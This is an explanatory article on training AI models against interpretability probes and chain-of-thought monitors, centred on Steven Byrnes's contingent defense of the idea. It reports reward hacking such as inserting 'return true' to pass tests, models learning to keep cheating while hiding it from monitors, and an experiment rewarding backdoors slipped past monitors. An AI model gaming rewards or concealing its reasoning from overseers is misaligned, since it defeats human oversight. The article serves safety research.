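# Interpretability-in-the-loop training and Steven Byrnes's contingent defense of it

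## What it means to train a model on an interpretability signal

Interpretability-in-the-loop training uses readings of an AI system's internal state to help decide how training changes that system. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, proposed the name in a February 2026 LessWrong post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He defines it as a learning algorithm that involves an inscrutable trained model, together with an interpretability system that feeds into the loss function or the reward function. Interpretability methods are ways of working out what happens inside a trained network. Researchers mostly use them to inspect a model without changing it. In interpretability-in-the-loop training, the model changes in response to the readings, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz have warned that it will change in ways that make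 the readings unreliable.

Training on an interpretability signal is attractive because some properties developers want are hard to see in a model's output. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) gives honesty as its motivating example, since a good lie can look like a true answer. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that developers may also want to specify that a model should act for the right reasons, and not only because it has worked out that someone is watching.

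A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters (written $\theta$ below). Text is converted to numbers, each layer turns one list of numbers into the next, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token, or word fragment. The intermediate lists are called activations (written $h$). In ordinary training, a formula called the loss turns the model's output into one number that is high when the output is bad, for instance when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Training software then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It does this through backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backward from the loss through every layer. The software then nudges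 each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response, an outside procedure gives it a reward (for example, 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails), and the update makes responses with high rewards more probable. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

The usual interpretability system in this line of work is a probe, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines as an auxiliary predictor, often linear, that decodes a labeled property from an internal vector. A researcher runs texts with and without the property through the model without changing its parameters, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to distinguish the two groups. A linear probe computes $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is a direction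 in the space of activations and $b$ is a constant. *The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a toy network of three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the subject is cats. If $w$ is that vector and $b$ is zero, an activation of (0.8, 0, 0.35) scores about 0.76 and an activation of (0, 0.9, 0) scores 0. A high score means that someone can decode the property at that point in the network, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the property.

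### A probe score in the loss

The most literal way to train on a probe is to add its score to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, s(h)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the score's weight relative to the ordinary task. Wehner and Fritz trained a small open model, Gemma-3-1B, this way. They fine-tuned it on toxic internet comments with the usual next-token loss, averaged the activations at layer 20 over all tokens in a batch, and added to the loss the probability of toxicity that a probe assigned to that average. They kept the probe's parameters frozen while gradients flowed through it into the model. They intended the method to let a model learn the information in unfiltered scraped text without learning its toxicity.

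What "through it" means is visible once one differentiates the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial s}{\partial h}$$

For a linear probe, the last factor, $\partial s / \partial h$, is $w$. (For a probe that outputs a probability, as Wehner and Fritz's does, it is $w$ times a positive number, so the direction is the same.) Every update therefore includes a push on the activations directly against the probe's direction. This is direct pressure because the gradient runs through the detector into the activations, with a separate correction for each of the thousands of numbers the probe reads. In the cat example, the score falls by the same amount whether the network stops representing cats or comes to carry the same information at (0, 0.9, 0), so the penalty term does not distinguish between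 these outcomes. Nanda describes this method as giving the model strong gradient signals on how to break the probe.

A group at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen used a more elaborate version in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). At each step the model generates new responses, one or more probes score every token, and the loss penalizes any token that scores above −1, where positive scores indicate harmfulness or dishonesty. Below −1 the penalty and its gradient are zero, so this penalty doesn't affect where the activations lie within the permitted region. A second term penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions on harmless exchanges. The group tried both frozen probes and probes that it kept refitting as the model changed.

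### A probe score in the reward

In reinforcement learning the score can go into the grade instead. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the altered reward as $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $s$ may be the output of a probe or another numerical reading of how strongly a response expresses some concept. The standard way to train on such a reward is a policy gradient. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the model gives to a response $y$; the update then follows

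$$(r - \lambda s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make response $y$ more likely. The first factor is a number that sets how far they move and, if it is negative, reverses the direction, and neither factor contains the derivative of $s$.

This is a little surprising, because the score does depend on the parameters when the probe reads the model under training. If one writes out the expected reward and differentiates it in full, the product rule gives two terms:

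$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \lambda s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \; - \; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s(h)\big]$$

The second term is the direct pressure from the previous formula. Policy-gradient methods omit it because they treat the reward as a fixed number supplied from outside. Taufeeque and colleagues make this argument formally in an appendix to *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). The argument holds for any algorithm that treats the reward this way, but would fail for one that also differentiated the reward.

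What remains is indirect pressure, which makes some outputs more or less likely and leaves the activations alone except as a by-product. It can still change a great deal. Suppose a coding model produces three responses to the same problem, with $\lambda$ set to 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Task reward $r$ | Probe score $s$ | $r - s$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempt, fails the tests | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
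| Hard-codes the expected answers, probe fires | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard-codes the expected answers, probe stays quiet | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Common algorithms compare each result with the average of the group, here about 0.27. The update then makes the first two responses less likely and the third more likely. The model happened to write a cheat that scored low on the probe, and training reinforced it without anyone telling the model how to lower the score. If the group also included an honest solution that passed the tests and scored 0.1, the update would favor that response most. The result therefore depends heavily on which responses are sampled. If the low-scoring cheat never appears, training can't reinforce it, although Byrnes points out that a plan partway toward evasion may earn part of the reward, and training can then reach full evasion in small steps.

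Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. As Bhalla and colleagues recall, the best policy under that penalty, which training moves toward, has a closed form that weights each response by its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Subtracting $\lambda s$ from the reward multiplies that weight by $\exp(-\lambda s/\beta)$. If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, a response that scores 0.7 higher than another has about half the relative odds it would otherwise have had. A low-scoring cheat keeps most of its weight, but that weight starts out small if the starting model almost never wrote the cheat.

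That calculation assumes that the score depends only on the text. When the probe reads the model being trained, the score for the same text can drift as the parameters change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *Features as Rewards*. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own dubious factual claims, and they rewarded each attempt with a probe's estimate of whether it had resolved the problem, multiplied by two grades for legibility and relevance. They froze both the probe and the network it read, running the trained model's text through a copy of the original model and taking the activations from there. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by writing something different. Low cost was a large part of the method's appeal. Computing rewards over the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for grading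 by a large model with web search.

That probe reads only an earlier version of the model it trains, so the method is a borderline case under the definition. It also resembles a conventional reward model, which is a language model with a linear layer on top that outputs a grade. A commenter under Nanda's post described such a reward model as more or less a probe on the last layer.

Wehner and Fritz tried another method with no gradient through the probe. Their model wrote five candidate replies to each prompt, and the probe scored them for toxicity. The lowest-scoring reply became the "chosen" one and the highest-scoring reply the "rejected" one. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard method that raises the probability of chosen text relative to rejected text. The probe was again frozen and supplied only the labels, so the pressure on the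 activations was indirect.

### Edited activations

One of the ways Nanda lists to use internals in training is to edit the activations while the model trains, which involves no score. Steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. Ablation removes the component of $h$ along $v$. The gradient comes from the ordinary loss, computed with the edit in place.

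To keep a model from learning a trait such as flattery from a dataset that rewards it, Bhalla and colleagues steer the model *toward* that trait during training. The steering already makes flattering responses likely, so training puts little pressure on the parameters to encode the tendency. They remove the steering after training. They treat this as the same operation as subtracting a score from the reward, and they group it with two other methods: filtering the training data for the concept, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the prompt so that the model doesn't absorb it as a general habit. All three methods are marginal cases under Byrnes's wording, because no interpretability reading feeds into the loss or the reward. The steering direction is normally fixed in advance, like a frozen probe, though a researcher could recompute it during training.

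### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen probe goes stale even when nobody trains against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A probe fitted to the original model and then left alone fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the run, while one refitted at every checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The network's internal layout had moved, and the old probe fitted it less well. (The comparison can't separate a rotated representation from information that the model has lost.)

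The obvious remedy is to keep refitting the probe. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments, "continuously updated" probes train for a few more steps from their current weights after each change to the model, while "retrained" probes start from scratch each time. Both use the same labeled texts as the first fit, with activations from the current model.

A model trained against a frozen probe can escape the penalty by moving its activations off one direction. A refitted probe tends to find the new direction, so the score stays low mainly if the behavior itself changes or if probes of that type can no longer separate the two kinds of text. The score can also stay low if the model's own writing drifts away from the labeled examples. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen group refits the probe in the hope of changing the behavior. Nanda worries that probes will stop working instead, because retraining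 one every hundred steps or so puts pressure on "the property of being probeable" in general, whereas after training against a frozen probe one can probably fit a new one and carry on. He also concedes that retraining probably makes the technique work better. The two positions lead to opposite predictions about what a freshly fitted probe will find in the finished model, which experiments can check.

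### How far the term stretches

Byrnes requires only that the interpretability system take in activations and output one or more numbers. In the comments under his post, he says it could be a linear probe, or even a team of human researchers who pause the model after every step of computation, study its activations for a week, and return a scheming score from 0 to 10. He acknowledges that this would make training impossibly slow. Gradients can't pass through a team of humans, so such a system could only exert indirect pressure.

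Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, draws the boundary elsewhere. A model produces an output X by a method M, and a technique T lets people analyze M; his rule is to train on X and never on M or T. He counts written reasoning as M, so the rule also covers chain-of-thought monitors, which read text, whereas probes read activations. His main example is OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, in which one language model reads another's reasoning for signs of cheating, such as a plan to subvert the tests in a coding task. OpenAI speaks of "directly optimizing" the chain of thought when the monitor's verdict goes into the reward, but the pressure is indirect in the sense used above, because the verdict is a number that multiplies a policy gradient.

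Mowshowitz doesn't think the distinction offers much protection. He quotes a fable by the researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog puts the chain of thought inside a `stop_gradient()` box, which blocks backpropagation, and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. Mowshowitz extends the point to any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model in any way. Even fixing a faulty test because the monitor caught a model exploiting it would create selection pressure, since the exploits that survive are the ones the monitor missed. OpenAI's researchers also raised this possibility, but they described the pressure as very slight and had not yet found empirical evidence for it.

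## Why training on the signal can ruin it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, made the case against training on interpretability in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Suppose developers have a detector of unaligned thoughts and train a model until the detector stops flagging any. Training will favor any change that reduces detections, whether it makes the model's thoughts more aligned or makes unaligned thoughts harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* Byrnes accepts that this argument applies to language models. Yudkowsky used the word "partially" for both effects, which leaves open how much training produces of each, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

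The same worry lies behind Mowshowitz's rule of training only on the output X, and never on the method M or the technique T. Developers need T to detect misbehavior. If they train on T's results, the model learns to defeat T, and they can no longer detect misbehavior in the cases where detection matters most. He grants that training on T can look good at first, because fooling a monitor is a harder solution to find than behaving well. A little pressure therefore tends to produce a model that avoids getting caught by not cheating. With a lot more pressure, he expects training to produce a model that fools the monitor.

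### A two-number example

An invented network with two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, is enough to show the mechanism. Its output is $h_1 + h_2$, and a probe reads only $h_1$. The activations start at (1, 0), so the output and the reading are both 1. Suppose that an output of 1 is a cheat that the task happens to reward, and that the loss is

$$L = (h_1 + h_2 - 1)^2 + \lambda h_1$$

where neither activation can go below zero. For simplicity, let training adjust the activations directly.

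At (1, 0) the task term is already at its minimum, so only the probe term has an effect, and it lowers $h_1$. The output then falls slightly below 1, and the task term pushes $h_1$ and $h_2$ up by equal amounts. The probe term's push on $h_1$ is stronger, so $h_1$ keeps falling while $h_2$ rises at the same rate. Meanwhile the output stays near $1 - \lambda/4$, which is 0.975 if $\lambda$ is 0.1. The process ends at (0, 1), where the output is 1 again, the probe reads 0 and the loss is exactly zero, though nothing in the network represents the probe or any plan to evade it.

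The network could also have brought the probe's reading to zero by no longer cheating, at (0, 0), but this would leave a task loss of 1. Without the task term, the same penalty moves the network from (1, 0) to (0, 0), and the cheating itself stops. If the probe instead read the sum $h_1 + h_2$, the network could not move the cheat out of its reach, and the output would settle at $1 - \lambda/2$, or at zero once $\lambda$ is 2 or more. The bad outcome therefore requires both a task that rewards the misbehavior and a detector that misses some of the ways the network can represent it. Real training often has both, since test suites reward some cheats and a linear probe reads only one direction among thousands.

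### OpenAI's experiment with a chain-of-thought monitor

Mowshowitz was responding to an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a frontier reasoning model on coding tasks by reinforcement learning. A second model, GPT-4o, read its chain of thought for signs of reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the work. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, the model in one case inserted "return true" where the task called for a complex function, because the tests checked only that the function finished. Two similar hacks spread to nearly all the training environments before staff blocked them by hand. A monitor that read the reasoning caught far more reward hacking than one that read only the actions.

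The researchers then put the monitor's verdict into the reward. With relatively little training, the agent became more capable and hacked no more than an agent trained without the monitor. With further training, it kept hacking but the monitor stopped catching it. As Mowshowitz recounts, the team also built a honeypot, a toy task with a simple cheat that was very easy to verify. On this task, the agent trained with the monitor cheated less than the ordinary agent, but still at a fairly high rate, and its remaining cheats did not trigger the monitor. The researchers could count those cheats only because they had planted the opportunity. On an ordinary task, with no ground-truth measure of cheating, the same agent would have looked aligned.

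This result matches both halves of Yudkowsky's sentence, since some of the cheating stopped and some became hidden. OpenAI's researchers recommended against applying strong optimization pressure to the reasoning of frontier models.

Josh Levy raised the best objection to the experiment in a comment that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes. The monitor received the agent's reasoning but none of its tool calls or code edits. Baker and colleagues chose this setup to study pressure on the reasoning in isolation, and they acknowledged that a monitor would more naturally get the whole record. Levy argues that the setup made obfuscation the easiest option, because the agent had to change only its written reasoning and could carry out the hack without disguising its actions. If the monitor had also received the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising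 both.

In terms of the two-number example, OpenAI's monitor read $h_1$ and Levy wants one that reads the sum. An Anthropic experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives him some support. The researchers rewarded the model for inserting subtle backdoors into code without alerting a monitor. The model used its reasoning to get backdoors past a monitor that read only the final code, and past one that also read the reasoning. When the training signal included both monitors, the model couldn't use reasoning to improve its success rate without setting off the reasoning monitor. The experiment tested one model under one amount of training, so an evasion may still exist, but it suggests that OpenAI's result depended on how much the monitor covered.

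Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research read the OpenAI result as a warning specifically about static monitors. Mowshowitz replied that a monitor that developers keep updating should have essentially the same effect, but he offered no experimental evidence.

### Keeping one detector out of training

Even if training on a detector improves behavior, it spoils the detector as a test. A model trained against a probe will score well on that probe whether or not it is aligned. Developers can therefore keep a held-out detector, one they don't use in training, to test the finished model.

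Matt MacDermott works out what this is worth in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes. Suppose developers have a list of training ideas, of which 10% yield an aligned model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 pass as well. If the developers run the test only at the end, discard every model that fails and start again with another idea, the model they keep is aligned with probability

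$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

Suppose instead that they put a penalty for failing the test into the loss, and that the test is easy to circumvent, so that a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to pass it. Training then makes that small change. Nearly every model passes, and about 10% of them are aligned, just as before the test existed. Unlike the 50%, which is a theorem, this figure depends on the assumption that circumventing the test is the shortest route to passing it. Levy thinks this assumption held in OpenAI's experiment because the monitor saw only the reasoning, and that it might not hold for a monitor that also saw the actions.

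Only 18% of models pass under the first strategy, so the developers should expect to do five or six complete training runs for each model they keep. The 50% also depends on how many of the ideas work. If only 1% did, about 8% of the models that passed the same test would be aligned. Adding a second test, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first, would raise MacDermott's 50% to 90%, which is a reason to keep several detectors in reserve. If none of the ideas works, no test will find an aligned model.

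Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, says that the core of the case against training on internals is the held-out detector. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the chain of thought, which is further upstream, and the activations, which are further upstream still. A developer who trains directly on the activations and then sees no more bad behavior has nothing further upstream to check. Nanda answers that internals are a broad category, so nonlinear probes may still work when linear ones fail, and a probe for one concept may still work when a probe for another fails. Whether this makes the method workable depends on how much the failures of the training probe and the held-out probe overlap. If the same change in a model defeats both, the held-out probe is of little use, however carefully developers kept it out of the loss.

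### Pressure that reaches the reasoning anyway

Discarding models that fail a test is also selection, though it uses no gradients, and Mowshowitz's strictest wording would cover it. It differs from training on the signal largely in how much selection it applies. Keeping a model that passes a test that 18% of candidates would pass amounts to about two and a half bits of selection, where one bit halves a set of options. Reinforcement learning can apply a monitor's verdict to response after response for a whole training run. MacDermott's calculation holds for the first few bits, and it gets weaker if the developers study which models failed and design the next idea around the test.

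Selection can also happen unintentionally. Mowshowitz discusses several ways, which OpenAI's paper lists. If users can see a model's reasoning, their ratings reward reasoning that looks nice, and training a model to follow usage policies can have a similar effect. Reasoning tokens also cost money, which tempts developers to train for shorter reasoning, and shorter reasoning gives a monitor less to read.

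OpenAI proposed keeping a model's reasoning monitorable by training only against monitors that never see it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, complicates the rule. Its experiments show that such training can still produce reasoning in which a monitor misses bad behavior. The paper describes two ways this happens. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the output, so a habit of producing safe-looking outputs may generalize to the reasoning.

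The other mechanism follows from the policy gradient. Write $c$ for the chain of thought, $y$ for the final output and $r(y)$ for a reward that depends on the output alone. The probability of the whole response is $\pi(c)\,\pi(y \mid c)$, so the update is

$$r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c) \; + \; r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)$$

The first term changes how the model reasons, even though no grader looked at the reasoning. If safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, training reinforces both. So a developer can follow Mowshowitz's rule exactly, training only on X, and still put pressure on M. The researchers also tested one mitigation for each mechanism and got a better trade-off between monitorability and task performance than ordinary training gives. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a reward that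 fails to specify what the developers wanted can also reduce monitorability, even with no monitor in training.

Some evidence suggests that the rule also forbids some harmless things. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), whose framework *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses, split the reward into one term for the output and one for the chain of thought. They classify the pair before training starts, and predict that monitorability will fall if the terms conflict, stay the same if they are unrelated, and improve if they are aligned. A monitor for reward hacking clearly creates a conflict, because the output term rewards the hack and the chain-of-thought term penalizes any sign of it. In the two-number example, deleting the task term removed the conflict, and the penalty then worked as intended. Kaufmann and colleagues trained language models in environments they had classified this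 way, and found that conflicting terms did reduce monitorability. They also found such terms hard to optimize, which may help explain why OpenAI's agent did well at first.

Bakker, Anwar and two coauthors went further in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) and trained on M deliberately. They rewarded a model for reasoning that is informative about its output, as measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward uses no monitor and no labels for bad behavior. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. On models with no such damage, it helped both chain-of-thought monitors and activation probes predict unsafe responses. A rule against ever training on M would forbid this method, although Yudkowsky's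 argument doesn't obviously apply to it, since the reward doesn't penalize a model for revealing a bad intention.

### What laboratories did in 2026

OpenAI adopted its researchers' recommendation as policy. In March 2026 Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for the company, described an ongoing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Such a commitment proved difficult to keep for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

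Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures. A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

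Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks an audit of 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. A random sample of that size would miss an 8% exposure only about once in 4,000 tries. The same audit would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. To catch that one, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in recorded episodes and checking whether the reward changes. In fairness to Anthropic, its risk report did not rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring.

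The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such exposures, ran it over past training runs, and found that graders had been reading the reasoning of some of its models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI reported that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and that its measure of monitorability stayed roughly constant over the affected training.

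Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. A rare effect is still possible. If a model mentioned power-seeking goals in one affected trajectory in a thousand, and the grader penalized it only there, the model could learn to stop mentioning them without any change in the overall score. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%, and also warns against fixating on accidental exposure, because spillover from output training and training on text from earlier models may well matter more.

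OpenAI included the rule in the training guidelines it published on September 29, 2026. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company was also evaluating monitorability during training and again before deployment.

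Those evaluations have not been reassuring. OpenAI tests how well a model can alter its reasoning on instruction, and regards a high score as a bad sign for monitoring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, on reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra reached 60.9%. In December, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment testing suggested several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

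## Steven Byrnes's exception: learners that keep beliefs and desires apart

Steven Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts such as compassion, because he thinks they may hold lessons for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects. He mostly writes about "brain-like" AGI, which would use algorithms similar to the brain's and hasn't been invented yet. His defense of interpretability-in-the-loop training started as a comment in the LessWrong thread *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, where someone had asked whether the company Goodfire was managing the risks of training on interpretability, the subject of its *Intentional design*. Byrnes answered that he had no opinion on Goodfire, or even on language models, but he thought some algorithms could connect interpretability outputs to a reward function in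 a way that might be very helpful for safety. He then expanded the comment into *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

In the post, Byrnes says he thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's argument is "100% right", and that straightforward interpretability-in-the-loop training of language models is "almost definitely a very bad idea". He would change his mind if interpretability became adversarially robust, so that people understood a model well enough that no problematic thoughts could escape detection, but he considers that unlikely. Separately, he claims that a certain brain-like version of the method avoids the obvious failure. It may fail for other reasons, and he is open to it not being viable at all. He concludes only that it is "not-obviously-doomed" and deserves more study.

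Byrnes wants the reward to depend on the AI's thoughts because he expects rewards based only on behavior to fail. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Under such a function, punishing an AI for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, and he argues that the AI will end up motivated to avoid getting caught. A reward that depends on thoughts could in principle distinguish lying from getting caught. Mowshowitz thinks developers should protect a monitor of the AI's thoughts from training, but Byrnes thinks the reward function badly needs the information such a monitor provides.

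### Compassion for an absent friend

Byrnes's main evidence is that people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out nearly blank and learns during life. The "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies, including the reward function. If a belief about an absent friend affects reward, the Steering Subsystem must be responding to particular activity inside a learned model of the world. That fits his definition of interpretability-in-the-loop training.

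One could object that the belief feels bad only by association with past occasions when a friend suffered in plain view. Byrnes answers a version of this objection in *Social drives 1* with the example of a spider. The genome can build a detector for a big spider in the field of view, but not for having reason to believe that a spider is nearby. If only the sight of the spider brought punishment, the thought of an unseen spider would feel bad for a while because of the resemblance, but the learner would eventually learn the difference, and closing its eyes would make it feel better. People don't learn this, so he concludes that the thought itself must trigger a real punishment signal.

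The system that reads the thoughts also has to keep working when nothing confirms its readings. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes proposes that the brain has a learned detector of other people, which updates only when hardwired cues such as a face or a voice show that someone is present. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it keeps responding to thoughts. It is a bit like a probe that researchers refit whenever they have labeled examples and freeze in between. He thinks this helps explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray friends who are absent. He also imagines being offered a small bubble tea for his spouse in return for vaporizing a planet of happy aliens he could never reach. He would refuse even if nobody could ever find out, because he would find it painful to think about the aliens.

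### Why the loop doesn't close

In Byrnes's model, the belief system learns by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its errors. The desire system gives each thought or plan a score, positive for good and negative for bad, and learns from reward. In *Valence & Beliefs*, part of a series on these scores, he points out that people don't spend all day opening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash. Someone who looks into an empty wallet comes to believe it is empty, however much they wanted money. A language model has no such division, because a reward changes the same parameters that compute its activations.

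The division between beliefs and desires is disputed. Active inference, a theory of the brain that treats desires as a kind of prediction, would blur it. Byrnes calls the theory "nonsense" in the February post and gives his argument in *Valence & Normativity*, an earlier part of the same series. He argues there that a person lying in bed can model getting up just as well as staying in bed, so something other than the ability to predict must determine which happens.

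Byrnes suggests a simplified model in which the desire system is a linear function of beliefs. The score for imagining a teddy bear on one's bed is then a weighted average of the scores for this teddy bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed, fuzzy things and so on. The score is $w \cdot b$, where $b$ is the list of numbers that represents the thought and $w$ is the list of learned weights.

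The two-number network from the previous section shows what difference this makes. There, a penalty on the first number moved a cheat from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where the probe couldn't read it. Suppose now that (1, 0) is how a brain-like learner represents a plan to cheat. A successful cheat earns 1, and the reward function subtracts twice the probe's reading, so the plan's reward $r$ is −1. The weights start at (0.6, 0), which gives the plan a score of 0.6, and the learner is inclined to carry it out. A standard rule for learning from the result is

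$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(r - w \cdot b)\,b$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, here 0.5. (The rule is a simplified form of temporal-difference learning, with later rewards left out.) The error $r - w \cdot b$ is −1.6, so the weights become (−0.2, 0) and the plan's score falls to −0.2. In Byrnes's model the brain tends to throw out thoughts with negative scores, so the learner drops the plan. But $b$ is still (1, 0), and if the thought comes up again the probe will still read 1.

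In an ordinary network, the same error would usually also adjust the layers that produce $b$. The corresponding rule for $b$, if training could adjust it directly, is

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha\,(r - w \cdot b)\,w$$

One step from the same starting point moves $b$ to (0.52, 0). This nearly halves the probe's reading, although the plan is the same cheat. No gradient passed through the probe, because the rule treats $r$ as a fixed number. Byrnes's arrangement prevents this as well as direct pressure on the reading, because it stops the reward from changing how the learner represents a given thought. He writes that "the loop doesn't close", meaning that the reading changes the reward, but the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs that the interpretability system reads.

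This works even if the score isn't linear, as long as the reward updates only the desire system. Linearity has counterexamples. A person who dislikes something may love the thought that it is about to end, even though that thought involves the same concept. In a passage of *Valence & Normativity* that he rewrote in June 2026, Byrnes says that only the brain's learned guess at the score is roughly linear, and that innate drives can override the guess. In the worked example, $w \cdot b$ is the guess and $r$ is the override. He admits that he hasn't sorted out all the details.

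### Plans the detector misses

On February 13, 2026, Byrnes added a correction to the February post, crediting a discussion with Rhys Gould. He had written that the interpretability system creates no gradient that directly undermines its own faithfulness, and he now called this oversimplified. Suppose the reward function includes a probe for deception, and the belief system already contains two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. Prediction errors won't push the learner toward the second plan or create that plan if it doesn't exist. But if the learner happens to try it, the reward will make the learner repeat it.

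In the example, the second plan is (0, 1). Its score starts at zero and its reward is 1, so the second weight rises to 0.5 after one trial and 0.75 after two. It approaches 1 with more trials. The plan's score can also rise through the small steps mentioned earlier. For example, a half-hidden cheat at (0.4, 0.6) earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the learner tries it after the weights have reached (−0.2, 0), they move to about (−0.14, 0.08). The fully hidden plan then has a positive score, although the learner has never tried it.

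This selection also reinforced the quiet cheat in the earlier table of coding responses, and here a brain-like learner has no advantage over a language model. Byrnes still thinks his setup is much less obviously doomed, because the reward can't directly manipulate the structure that the belief system has learned, so it won't insert a hidden plan that doesn't fit that structure.

How reassuring this is depends on what the probe reads. If it reads a general concept of deception, prediction errors will tend to preserve that concept because it helps the learner predict other people, and deceptive plans that don't activate it may be hard to find. A probe that responds only to a few familiar kinds of lie would miss many deceptive plans, and a learner clever enough to invent technologies could presumably think of some of them. Ordinary learning can also make a frozen probe out of date, as it did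 in the coding experiment described earlier, because a belief system keeps reorganizing for reasons unrelated to reward.

### How desires get back into beliefs

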